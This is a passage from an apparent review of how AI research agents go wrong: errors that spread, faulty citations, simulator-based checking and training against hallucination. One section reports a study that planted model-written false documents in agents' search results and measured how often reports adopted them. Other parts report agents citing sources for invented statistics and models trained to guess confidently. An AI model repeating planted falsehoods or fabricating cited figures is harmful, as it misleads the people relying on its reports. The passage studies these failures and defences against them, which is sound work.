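OpenScholar searches a few times and writes one answer. A research agent may go through dozens of rounds of planning, searching and note-taking before it writes a report, and each round can build on a mistake in an earlier one. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that the coming season's influenza is a pandemic strain. It will then search for pandemic studies and summarise and cite them correctly, but the report's numbers will be wrong for the official's purpose.

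Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked every visible step of six agents, from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI and Salesforce. They split each run into planned actions and single claims, then looked for four kinds of error:

- claims that the retrieved documents don't support, or that cite the wrong document
- relevant evidence that the agent retrieved but didn't use
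- plans that misread the question or leave out one of its conditions
- planned steps that rest on an earlier error.

Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong document. OpenAI's agent neglected 4% of the conditions in the questions, and Salesforce's neglected 28%. An ordinary user would see lower rates, because Zhan and colleagues picked questions on which two other agents had done badly and added 25 that have no answer.

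Salesforce's agent correctly declined to answer 80% of the unanswerable questions, but it got none of the 25 comparable answerable questions right. Gemini answered 12% of the answerable questions correctly and never recognised an unanswerable one. Declining to answer is therefore of little use unless the agent can also find answers that exist.

To study how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues linked each error to later ones that followed from it. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues call this a domino effect, but it seems to be uncommon in the plans, since only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps were based on an earlier error. Some of the links between claims may also have another cause, since an agent that reads the same misleading page twice can make the same mistake twice without the first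 causing the second.

Agents also used far fewer retrieved passages as the run went on, even where the later documents were more relevant. They more often ignored evidence that appeared in only a few passages. Among groups of similar passages that were all highly relevant, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones.

Part of that gap comes from the method, because a group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger groups are more likely to count. Still, a preference for repeated evidence would be harmful in science, where one careful trial can outweigh many small studies.

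### Tracing an error to the component that made it

Many research agents are teams of models. A searcher summarises what it finds, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences in finished reports back through such teams.

Suppose a report contains C7, which states that closing schools halves transmission. The method first checks whether C7 follows from the notes that the orchestrator received. If the notes make the same claim, the orchestrator copied it faithfully, and the method next checks the researcher's notes against the searcher's summary. If the summary mentions only children's contacts, the researcher introduced the error.

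At each stage, the method distinguishes four kinds of claim: those with no support, those that rely on uncited material, those that have lost their citation, and those with incomplete citations. On 50 sentences, its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

Hirsch and colleagues applied it to three leading open-source systems on 20 tasks. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model. TrajectoryKit's typical error was to cite a source for a precise statistic it had invented, like the 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper.

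In AI-Q, the researcher was the least reliable component. It made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. But the method traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. About 30% of those errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation errors.

The difference arises partly because the report uses only some of the researcher's notes, and partly because the method works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore probably overstates how many errors start with the orchestrator, though it does show where a developer could catch them.

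Components that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's single-document summaries were wrong in 0.9% of sentences, while AI-Q's multi-document summaries were wrong in 62.0%. The two systems use different models, so the number of documents can't be the only cause, but combining sources is a weak point.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. Replacing the researcher's notes with extracts from the sources raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. These figures have standard errors of three to four points, so both gains of about five points could be due to chance. The first fix also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is firmer evidence that it helps.

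The findings about early and late errors are compatible because Zhan and colleagues looked at where chains of errors start, while Hirsch and colleagues looked at which component last contributed to a faulty sentence. A developer therefore has reason to check both the first notes and the final draft.

### When a retrieved document is wrong

Both studies judge an agent against its sources, so an agent that faithfully repeats a false document passes. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often that happens. They chose a false conclusion for each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench and had a model write documents arguing for it in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. They then put the documents where the agents would search and counted how many reports adopted the false conclusion.

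The main tests used two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. No report reached the false conclusion without the planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more made little difference: the rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

Timing had the largest effect. Reports adopted the conclusion 40.5% of the time when the document arrived before the research began, 44.2% when it arrived in the middle, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing. Sources the agent finds later can offset an earlier document. The results of a last-minute search to fill a gap therefore deserve more checking than those of any other search.

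The rate also depended on how the documents were presented. With three documents per task, it was 61.0% for papers and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the papers to low-authority institutions lowered their rate to 46.2%. Format and institution are generally reasonable cues, but they are easy to fake.

Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as the user's own files, which may have made Gemini more likely to accept them. The rate was only 8% for low-authority sources.

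The agents' models could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had all rejected it. Those three models often accepted the same documents when their task was to write a report instead of to check a document.

Two defences partly helped: an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other sources confirmed it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. The table shows the range of results across the three models running DeerFlow.

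| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Check after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, using both defences was worse than using either alone. The checking agent searched the same pool of documents, so it could find the false ones again and take them as confirmation.

All of these rates apply to cases where the search results already include a convincing false document. How often that happens in ordinary research is unknown, so the 54.7% is not an estimate of the share of reports that are wrong in practice.

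### When sources disagree

Retrieval can also introduce contradictions into an answer even when every source is sound. Each of C1, C2 and C3 could cite a paper that supports it, for instance because the papers studied different strains. The answer would score well on citation precision and recall even though the three claims cannot all be true.

Cutting papers into short blocks makes this more likely. The block with a paper's main result may not mention whom the researchers studied. That information is in the methods section, which the ranking step may not select. An answer could therefore leave out that the study behind C7 was restricted to children. A bonus for highly cited papers also tends to favour older ones, which have had more time to collect citations, so an outdated estimate can outrank its correction. Some of the experts who rated OpenScholar's answers complained of outdated papers.

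Writing a good answer starts with checking whether the sources really disagree. Suppose a search on school closures returns three studies, invented here as an example. The first, done during a pandemic, found that children had half as many contacts while schools were closed. The second found 15% fewer infections across a region during a two-week school holiday in an ordinary season. The third used a computer model to predict a 30% lower peak in hospital cases.

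"Closing schools reduces transmission by 15% to 50%" would be a bad summary, because the three studies measured different outcomes (contacts, infections and hospital cases). A better answer would tell the official that the second study is closest to the question, give its result with the population and the length of the closure, and mention the other two studies and what each measured. It should offer a reason for the different results only if the sources give one.

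Researchers can combine studies that used the same methods on the same question in a meta-analysis, which calculates an overall effect and how consistent it is across studies. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* points out that this is difficult when methods and experimental designs vary, because the results may have no common scale. If a language model averages such results anyway, its answer will contain a number that no study supports.

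Current systems can judge fairly well which way the literature leans. *EMBL AI Librarian* includes a test with 419 claims about interactions between proteins and between other signalling molecules. Experts had labelled each claim as supported, refuted or left uncertain by the literature. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a system that keeps searching until it has enough evidence agreed with the experts on 80% of the claims, compared with 51% for a single prompt with an ordinary literature search and 43% for OpenScholar's method. But these systems give only a verdict, and someone acting on it also needs to know which populations the studies on each side examined and which methods they used.

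### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval would considerably improve parts of the influenza answer. The model could cite real sources for C1 and C2, with figures for the right strain and year. It might also narrow C6, on cold, dry air, to a claim about laboratory experiments, although a model can still exaggerate a passage it has retrieved.

Retrieval would not make an answer's claims consistent, since none of OpenScholar's six steps compares one claim with another. OpenScholar also can use at most the abstract of a paper that isn't open access, so it could miss a limitation that appears only in the full text.

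C4 and C8 are forecasts of the timing and size of the hospital peak, which no paper can report in advance. For these forecasts, the official needs a calculation that starts from this season's transmission rate and immunity.

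## Checking claims with a scientific simulator

A scientific simulator can calculate a figure to compare with a forecast like C8, that hospital cases will peak at 1,500. A simulator is a program that works out how a system changes over time from a starting point and a set of rules. An epidemic simulator starts with the numbers of immune, infected and susceptible people, then calculates day by day how many catch the disease, recover or go to hospital.

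The result holds only if the settings are right. To check C8, someone has to attach conditions to it, for example "If each patient would infect 2.2 others in a population without immunity, and 10% of people are immune, hospital cases will peak at 1,500."

The simplest epidemic model shows how much the settings matter. It divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered, and if few people are infectious at the start, the share infectious at the peak is:

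peak = s − (1 + ln(R₀ × s)) / R₀

Here s is the share of people who are susceptible at the start. With C1 and C2, R₀ is 2.2 and s is 0.9, so 13.5% of people are infectious at the peak. If C2 and C3 are right instead, R₀ is about 1.56 and the peak is 4.1%. The conflict between C1, C2 and C3 therefore changes the peak more than threefold, and someone has to resolve it before running a simulator.

### How SimulRAG works

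SimulRAG, which Xu and colleagues introduced in September 2025 and later revised, uses a simulator as a source to retrieve from, much as other systems retrieve papers. It goes through seven steps:

1. Answer. A language model writes five answers without the simulator, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Split and merge. The model extracts the 8 to 12 most important claims from each answer and merges them into one list without duplicates.
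3. Score. Each claim gets a confidence score, its closeness centrality, which tends to be higher when more of the answers support it.
4. Select. The model reads the simulator's handbook, which describes its settings and outputs, and decides whether the simulator can check each claim. Only claims that it can check and that score below 0.4 go on to step 6.
5. Run. The model turns the question into settings. A program rejects misnamed settings and values outside the permitted range, and the model tries again. The simulator then runs once, and a template turns its output into a few sentences.
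6. Check. The model compares each selected claim with those sentences. It keeps the claim, corrects it, or leaves it alone because the output doesn't cover it.
7. Rewrite. Every claim that went through step 6 gets a new score of 1. The model drops all claims that still score below 0.4 and writes the final answer from the rest.

Under these rules, a confident claim reaches the final answer without a check, and a doubtful claim that the simulator can't check is dropped. The published procedure also has a gap. If the model wrongly selects a claim in step 4 and then finds in step 6 that the output doesn't cover it, the claim still gets a score of 1, as if the simulator had confirmed it.

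### Correcting C8

Suppose the official's question gives the settings: R₀ is 2.2, 10% of people are immune, the season starts on October 7, and the virus spreads moderately less well outside winter. Only one of the five answers contains C8, and three give other numbers. C8 scores 0.35, and the handbook lists the hospital peak among the simulator's outputs, so SimulRAG selects C8.

The simulator's output, invented for this example, is a median peak of 2,200 hospital cases seven weeks after the start. The model changes C8 to "Hospital cases will peak at 2,200." The three conflicting numbers probably also have low scores, and the model would correct each to 2,200.

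The corrected C8 has a source but is still overstated. The 2,200 is a median, so half of the simulated seasons had a peak at least that high. All the simulations also used the settings in the question. The instructions for step 6 call for the smallest possible change and forbid adding information, so the model would probably not mention the median or the settings. A better correction would be "If R₀ is 2.2 and 10% of people are immune, a simulation gives a median peak of about 2,200 hospital cases."

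SimulRAG would probably leave C6 and C7 uncorrected. The simulator takes seasonality as a setting, so it can't show what causes winter epidemics, and the handbook's epidemic settings don't include school closures. SimulRAG would keep either claim if it had a high score and remove it if it had a low one.

### Results

Xu and colleagues tested SimulRAG on 1,000 questions about climate, 1,000 about epidemics and 200 about urban planning. One climate question is how much warmer a named city will be in 2041 than in 1994 under a given emissions scenario. A typical urban planning question is how a lower speed limit and coordinated traffic lights will change travel times and emissions. Each question includes about six settings.

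The reference answers come from the simulators. A language model judged the claims that the simulators cover, and PhD students judged the rest. A claim counted as true only if it was both correct and relevant to the question. In a check of 30 questions per subject, two experts agreed with the model's judgements 95.8% of the time.

The main comparison used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with two simpler methods. One gives the model the simulator's output before it writes, and the other has the model revise a finished answer in light of the output. There were two measures:

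- *Informativeness* is the number of different true claims in an answer. SimulRAG's answers had 30.4% more than those of the better simple method, on average.
- *Factuality* is the share of claims that are true, so it is a form of factual precision. SimulRAG's was 16.3% higher on average.

If a simple method produced ten true claims and seven false ones, gains of this size would mean about 13 true claims and six false ones. All of the methods had the simulator's output, so the gains come from how SimulRAG uses it. Some of the extra claims probably come from writing five answers instead of one. It is unclear which tests the two averages cover, because the first version of the paper had no urban planning questions and reported the same figures.

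A separate comparison used ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The model ran the simulator before answering, then wrote either a short answer or a long one with as many claims as it could. This comparison included a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each cell gives factuality, then informativeness.

| Subject | Model | Short ReAct | Long ReAct | SimulRAG |
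|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | GPT-4o | 97.1% / 4.8 | 39.5% / 9.0 | 85.4% / 9.6 |
| Climate | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.4% / 6.8 | 52.6% / 11.2 | 87.7% / 10.8 |
| Epidemics | GPT-4o | 76.4% / 6.5 | 55.9% / 14.7 | 90.2% / 18.7 |
| Epidemics | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% / 7.2 | 47.7% / 13.9 | 91.1% / 18.5 |
| Urban planning | GPT-4o | 89.2% / 6.6 | 75.7% / 15.4 | 91.0% / 14.3 |
| Urban planning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.2% / 9.2 | 62.6% / 18.1 | 94.4% / 18.8 |

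SimulRAG did best on epidemics. With GPT-4o, its answers had nearly three times as many true claims as the short ReAct answers, and both had about two false ones. On climate questions, the short answers may be the better choice. They had about five claims, nearly all true, and the reference answers average only 3.6 claims. SimulRAG's answers had about five more true claims but also one or two false ones, and the extra detail doesn't justify those errors for someone who wanted a single temperature.

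### Which claims to check

Xu and colleagues also varied how many claims the system could check. They measured the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) and recall (the share of true claims that are accepted). Compared with no checking, F1 rose by 5.2 points when the system checked 15% of the claims, by 8.5 points at 25% and by 14.1 points at 45%. Checking the remaining 55% added only 2.2 points.

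The final gain is small partly because the simulator can't check many of the remaining claims. Step 4 excluded 34.5% of the climate claims, 41% of the epidemic claims and 50.4% of the urban planning claims. According to the paper, human reviewers confirmed that the simulators couldn't check most of the excluded claims.

Leaving out claims the simulator couldn't check sometimes helped more than choosing the most doubtful claims. With GPT-4o on epidemics, checking a random 45% of the claims gave an F1 of 0.658. Checking the most doubtful 45% gave 0.704, and also leaving out claims the simulator couldn't check raised it to 0.816. In climate, leaving out such claims added only about three points.

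So the official can use a simulator to check the timing and size of the hospital peak (C4, C5 and C8), but probably little else in the influenza answer.

### Agreement with the simulator is not accuracy

The simulators that SimulRAG uses to correct claims also supply the reference answers. In step 6, the prompt tells the model to assume that the simulator's output is 100% correct. If a simulator's numbers were all twice as high as they should be, SimulRAG would score just as well. The results show that SimulRAG reliably transfers a simulator's output into an answer, but not that the answer matches the real world.

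Some of the published reference answers look doubtful. Four of the five urban planning examples include a "green wave" of coordinated traffic lights, and vehicle idling time falls by exactly 93.1% in all four. Yet traffic increases by 22% in one and decreases by 31% in another. A real city seems unlikely to see the same drop in idling time in both cases.

Two of the epidemic examples are also difficult to reconcile. Both have an R₀ of 2.6 and 10% immunity. The hospital peak is 11,941 for North Carolina and Massachusetts, with moderate seasonality, but 4,308 for Colorado, North Carolina, Vermont and South Carolina, with no seasonality. The second group has more people and no seasonal slowdown, so one would expect a higher peak. There may be an explanation, such as a difference in how the simulator combines states, but a model would lose points for an answer that casts doubt on the 4,308 figure.

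The simulator for the epidemic questions is a neural network that imitates GLEAM, a large epidemic model. Zahedi, Wu and colleagues describe the network in *GLEAM-AI*, where it learned from fewer than 5,300 GLEAM simulations. According to its developers, it runs about 200 times faster than GLEAM and closely matches its results. Such imitations can have substantial errors, though. The network in *Graph Neural Network Surrogates to leverage Mechanistic Expert Knowledge* (2024), which imitates a different epidemic model, was off by 10% to 27%. If the figure of 2,200 were off by 27%, GLEAM's own figure could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 3,000.

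The original model can also be wrong about the epidemic. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared projections from up to nine teams per round with what happened between 2021 and early 2023. The teams gave ranges that should have contained the real number 95% of the time. For hospital admissions, the typical model's ranges contained it only 42% of the time. Combining the models raised this to 80%.

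Part of the error came from the scenarios, because new variants that nobody had anticipated invalidated their assumptions after 22 weeks on average. But even in weeks when the assumptions were close to reality, the combined projection correctly identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning. Influenza is more familiar than COVID-19 was, so the figures may be better for an ordinary season, but one median from one model is still weak support for a claim like C8.

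A small error in the settings can matter as much as an error in the model. In the simple model above, lowering R₀ from 2.2 to 1.9 reduces the peak by about a third. If hospital cases fell in proportion, they would peak at about 1,500, the number that SimulRAG replaced. Published estimates of R₀ for a single epidemic can differ by more than 0.3. SimulRAG runs the simulator only once, so the official should run it with several plausible values of R₀ and report the range of results before changing C8.

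### Correcting claims one at a time

SimulRAG corrects the pooled claims one at a time, so contradictions between them can survive. Suppose all five answers put the hospital peak in mid-January, as C5 does, because influenza often peaks in winter. C5 then gets a high score, so SimulRAG doesn't check it with the simulator. C4, which gives seven weeks, appears in only one answer and gets a low score, so SimulRAG checks it and the simulator confirms it. Both claims go into the final answer, even though the simulation that confirmed C4 would have refuted C5.

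A correction can also create a new conflict. If one of the five answers had added that the region's 1,800 hospital beds would be enough, that claim would have been consistent with the original peak of 1,500 but not with the corrected peak of 2,200. SimulRAG wouldn't check the claim again after correcting C8.

The only protection is an instruction in the prompt for the final answer to prefer "the most specific and detailed information" when claims conflict. That rule happens to favour C4 over C5, but a false claim can be as specific as a true one, and the prompt doesn't indicate which claims the simulator has confirmed. The rule doesn't help with C1, C2 and C3, because they are equally specific and the model would first have to notice that they conflict.

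Neither informativeness nor factuality measures whether the claims are consistent with each other. An analysis in the appendix found 165 explicit errors among about 21,000 claims, or 0.78%. About 70% of these were mistakes in rewriting a claim, 25% were wrong decisions about whether the simulator could check it, and 5% were failures to find the right settings. None of these categories covers contradictions between claims. The 0.78% also can't be an overall error rate, because between 6% and 15% of the claims in the answers were false in the ReAct comparison.

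A simple improvement would be to check every claim that the simulator covers, including the confident ones. The simulation has already run by then, so each extra check needs only another call to the language model. This change would catch C5. Conflicts involving claims outside the simulator's scope would still require a method like QXR.

### Running the wrong simulation

A simulator can also calculate correctly from the wrong input. If the model in step 5 used the 1.4 in C3 as R₀, the program would accept the value because it is within the permitted range. The simulator would then calculate a much lower peak, and SimulRAG would wrongly revise C8 to match it.

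Xu and colleagues tested step 5 with 600 questions, and the program had to ask GPT-4o to try again 30 times, 23 of them because it had used the wrong name for a setting. These figures cover only invalid settings, and valid settings can still be wrong. The test questions make this step easy because they state R₀, immunity and the start date. A health official would be more likely to ask how bad the coming season will be, and the model would then have to choose the settings itself.

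When models write more of the simulation, they often make mistakes that don't trigger an error message. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, gave models 220 descriptions of physical problems, such as heat flow, to set up in a simulation program called MOOSE. Of the simulations that ran, 41% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% of those by GPT-5.4 and 60% of those by DeepSeek V4 Flash solved a different problem from the one described. In one illustration, a wall that should block a substance absorbs it instead, and the simulation still produces a plausible picture.

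In a variant of the test where the models also wrote down what they intended to simulate, the share was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The OpenAI models ran with their reasoning turned off, so they might do better in normal use. Most of the mistakes mattered, since 56 of the 63 faulty simulations that Song and colleagues could compare with an expert's gave results that differed by more than 1%.

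They found the mistakes by comparing the equations in each simulation file with the expert's. A new question has no expert version, so they also tried comparing the file with the model's own interpretation of the request. This helped GPT-6 Sol but made GPT-5.4's simulations worse, because GPT-5.4 had misread some requests and then changed correct equations to match its misreadings. For the influenza question, the equivalent precaution is to show the official the settings before the simulation runs. Someone who knows the region could spot a wrong R₀ in seconds but might find the resulting hospital peak reasonable.

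A model may also skip the simulator. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a system that uses simulations to decide how much power a new connection to an electricity grid can carry. At one location the limit was 3.9 megawatts, but DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without running a simulation. The developers added a program that searches answers for numbers that no simulation produced. It recognises numbers only when they are written in certain ways, so it can miss some.

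### Comparing several simulators

Running different simulators on the same question shows how much a result depends on their assumptions. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) presents MechSim, which runs this comparison and tries to explain the results. For each simulator, language models draw a graph of its variables and how they affect one another, and list its assumptions. MechSim accepts an explanation only if each of its claims can be traced to a path in a graph, fits the simulator's output and published evidence, and, where possible, is supported by further runs.

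For those further runs, MechSim changes one setting or assumption, φ, and compares the average results:

sensitivity = average result with φ₂ − average result with φ₁

Yang and colleagues use school closures as an example. A simulator may predict that closing schools lowers the peak of an epidemic, but the reason could be that children infect each other less, that families travel less, or that the simulator assumes a certain pattern of contacts. C7 is unclear in the same way. Suppose the average hospital peak falls from 2,200 to 1,900 cases when schools close and adults behave as before, but to 1,200 when parents also stay at home. The sensitivity to parents' behaviour is then −700 cases, more than twice the effect of closing the schools alone. An answer that gave only one figure for school closures would leave out what it assumes about adults' behaviour.

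Most tests of MechSim again used a simulator as the truth, but a more detailed one than those MechSim could consult. In the COVID-19 test, MechSim recommended policies, and the detailed simulator determined which were best. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% of MechSim's top three recommendations were among the best policies, compared with 71% for the strongest alternative method. MechSim had the best score in 31 of 36 such comparisons, which covered three language models and tests on COVID-19, measles and supply chains.

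In one test on real data, MechSim had to choose which of six epidemic models would best predict US deaths from COVID-19 four weeks ahead. Choices were scored by regret, the error of the chosen model minus the error of the best one, so a perfect score is 0. MechSim scored 2.04 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (against 2.59 for the best alternative), 2.16 with DeepSeek V3.2 (against 2.38) and 1.65 with Qwen3-235B (against 1.76). The gains are modest, and MechSim didn't always find the best model, but this is better evidence than agreement with a simulator that also produced the answers.

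The evidence for the explanations is weaker because language models graded them. For COVID-19, other methods scored higher on faithfulness with two of the three models.

### Rerunning a published calculation

Some claims rest on a calculation that a checker can repeat. If an answer cites a paper in which a computer model predicted a 30% lower hospital peak, an agent can try to rebuild the model and see whether it gets 30%. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), tests of this ability check three things: whether the code runs, whether its output matches the published result, and whether the work meets a list of criteria.

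Agents aren't yet reliable enough for a failed attempt to reproduce a claim to count as evidence against it. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) tested them on 85 claims that experts had identified as reproducible. The agents often failed, especially when they had only the text of the paper. They left out steps, departed from the published method or couldn't get the software to run. Writing code was seldom the main obstacle. Because the test included only claims thought to be reproducible, it doesn't show whether an agent would recognise one that isn't. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends this kind of test to 12 areas of research and replays the agents' work instead of relying on their reports.

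A successful rerun also has limits. If the researchers assumed that adults avoid one another whenever schools close, the agent will assume this too and get the same 30%. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that in much of science only experiments, controls and independent replications, not more analysis, can settle whether a claim is true. The official can't run an experiment on the coming season, but can compare the simulated curve with hospital admissions from the first weeks and rerun the simulator with corrected settings if the two differ.

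## Training models to make fewer unsupported claims

Checking answers takes work every time someone asks a question. Developers can also train a model to make fewer unsupported claims, which takes a lot of work once but adds little to the work of producing each answer.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions well, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages encourage confident guesses.

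### Why models guess

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new, which gives an estimate of how many such facts the sample is missing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

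Kalai and colleagues relate a model's errors of any kind to how well its probabilities separate valid statements from false ones. Suppose a set of statements is half valid and half false, and each is sorted as one or the other by the probability the model assigns to it. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the share sorted wrongly, so if 10% are sorted wrongly, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong. This bound holds when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities match the training text overall. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but pretraining trains models to imitate text, which such a model would do badly.

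Post-training could correct this, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.05 points, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. On such tests, "Hospital cases will peak at 1,500" (C8 in the influenza answer) would score better on average than "Nobody can know the number yet".

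Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth this on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its probability of being correct is greater than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so answering gains an average of 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure and loses 0.2 for one that is 70% sure. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67%.) Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to use this scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little influence.

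Their survey shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't show that this caused models to guess. *KARL* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When researchers trained models on short questions and rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose and the models stopped abstaining altogether.

### Why rewarding "I don't know" is difficult

Changing the reward can make a model refuse instead of guessing. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar jump in abstention. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored −1. When abstaining also scored −1, models answered nearly every question. When abstaining scored −0.9, they answered far fewer, and raising that score further, up to 0, made little difference.

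The jump probably comes from how GRPO, a common RL method, scales scores. GRPO has the model answer a question several times, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of four attempts are wrong and score −1, and the fourth is "I don't know". The fourth attempt's adjusted score is 1.73 whether its original score is −0.9 or 0, so scoring abstention slightly above a wrong answer trains the model to abstain as strongly as scoring it well above one. According to *KARL*, groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions account for most of what a model learns about abstaining.

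In a more encouraging result, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. So the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose is sound for grading tests, but using it directly as a training reward takes more care than just applying the formula.

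The theory is also limited in how it defines errors. It builds on a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, defines a fact as whatever the source of the training text contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes anything that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct new scientific result. The 2025 version lets any set of statements count as errors, but it treats a whole answer as either valid or invalid, however many claims the answer makes.

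A model may state a fact correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a longer answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models for the same five facts, both separately and in a single combined question. Almost all the models were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, though the later questions may also have been harder. Teaching a model when to decline short questions may therefore not be enough to prevent errors in long answers.

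### Fine-tuning on claims the model believes

The obvious training material for a more accurate model is accurate text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found something better: the model's own writing, with the claims it seems not to believe taken out. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten texts about each subject, and another model splits them into claims.
2. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity as it processes each claim, and predicts whether the claim is true.
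3. A language model joins the claims that pass into a new text. If none pass, the new text is a refusal.
4. The researchers train the original model on these texts.

They tested it on biographies, plots and medical terms such as "lymphogranuloma venereum", using three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives Llama 2's results for the medical terms, with its answers checked against Wikipedia.

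| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 68.3 | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 48.9% | 12.0 | 16.3% |
| Own writing, random claims kept | 41.2% | 13.5 | 9.1% |
| Own writing, checked against Wikipedia | 57.9% | 10.0 | 8.3% |
| Own writing, checked by the probe | 65.1% | 9.2 | 17.5% |

Training on the probe's selection worked better than training on the Wikipedia check's selection, even though the probe let through more false claims. The likely reason is that training on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, teaches a model to make claims its earlier training doesn't support. This might also partly explain why further training on scientific papers didn't make models more accurate in SciFactCheck.

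The training also made answers less detailed, with Llama 2 dropping from about 23 supported claims per answer to about six. Some of that loss comes from the study's design, because the researchers kept all the training texts equally short to make the comparison fair. The shorter texts explain only part of the gain in accuracy, since keeping random claims raised accuracy by eight points, compared with 32 when the probe chose which claims to keep.

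### Preference training on better and worse answers

Fine-tuning shows a model only good examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × (log of the better answer's new probability / old probability − log of the worse answer's new probability / old probability))

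Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried to train Llama 3.1 8B at Meta to make fewer unsupported claims. They first trained the model to reason before answering. They then had it write ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions and measured the precision of each answer with VeriScore. For training, they took the two answers from each set that were furthest apart in precision, if the gap was over ten points and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without the length rule the model would learn to be brief.

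On six sets of questions, average precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 25.7. But the model also became less helpful. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward

The same team got better answers from RL, where the model is scored on what it writes during training and not on a fixed set of pairs. If an answer has T claims and F of them are supported, the reward is:

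F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term measures precision, the second rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. The table shows the effect of changing the weights λ and μ.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
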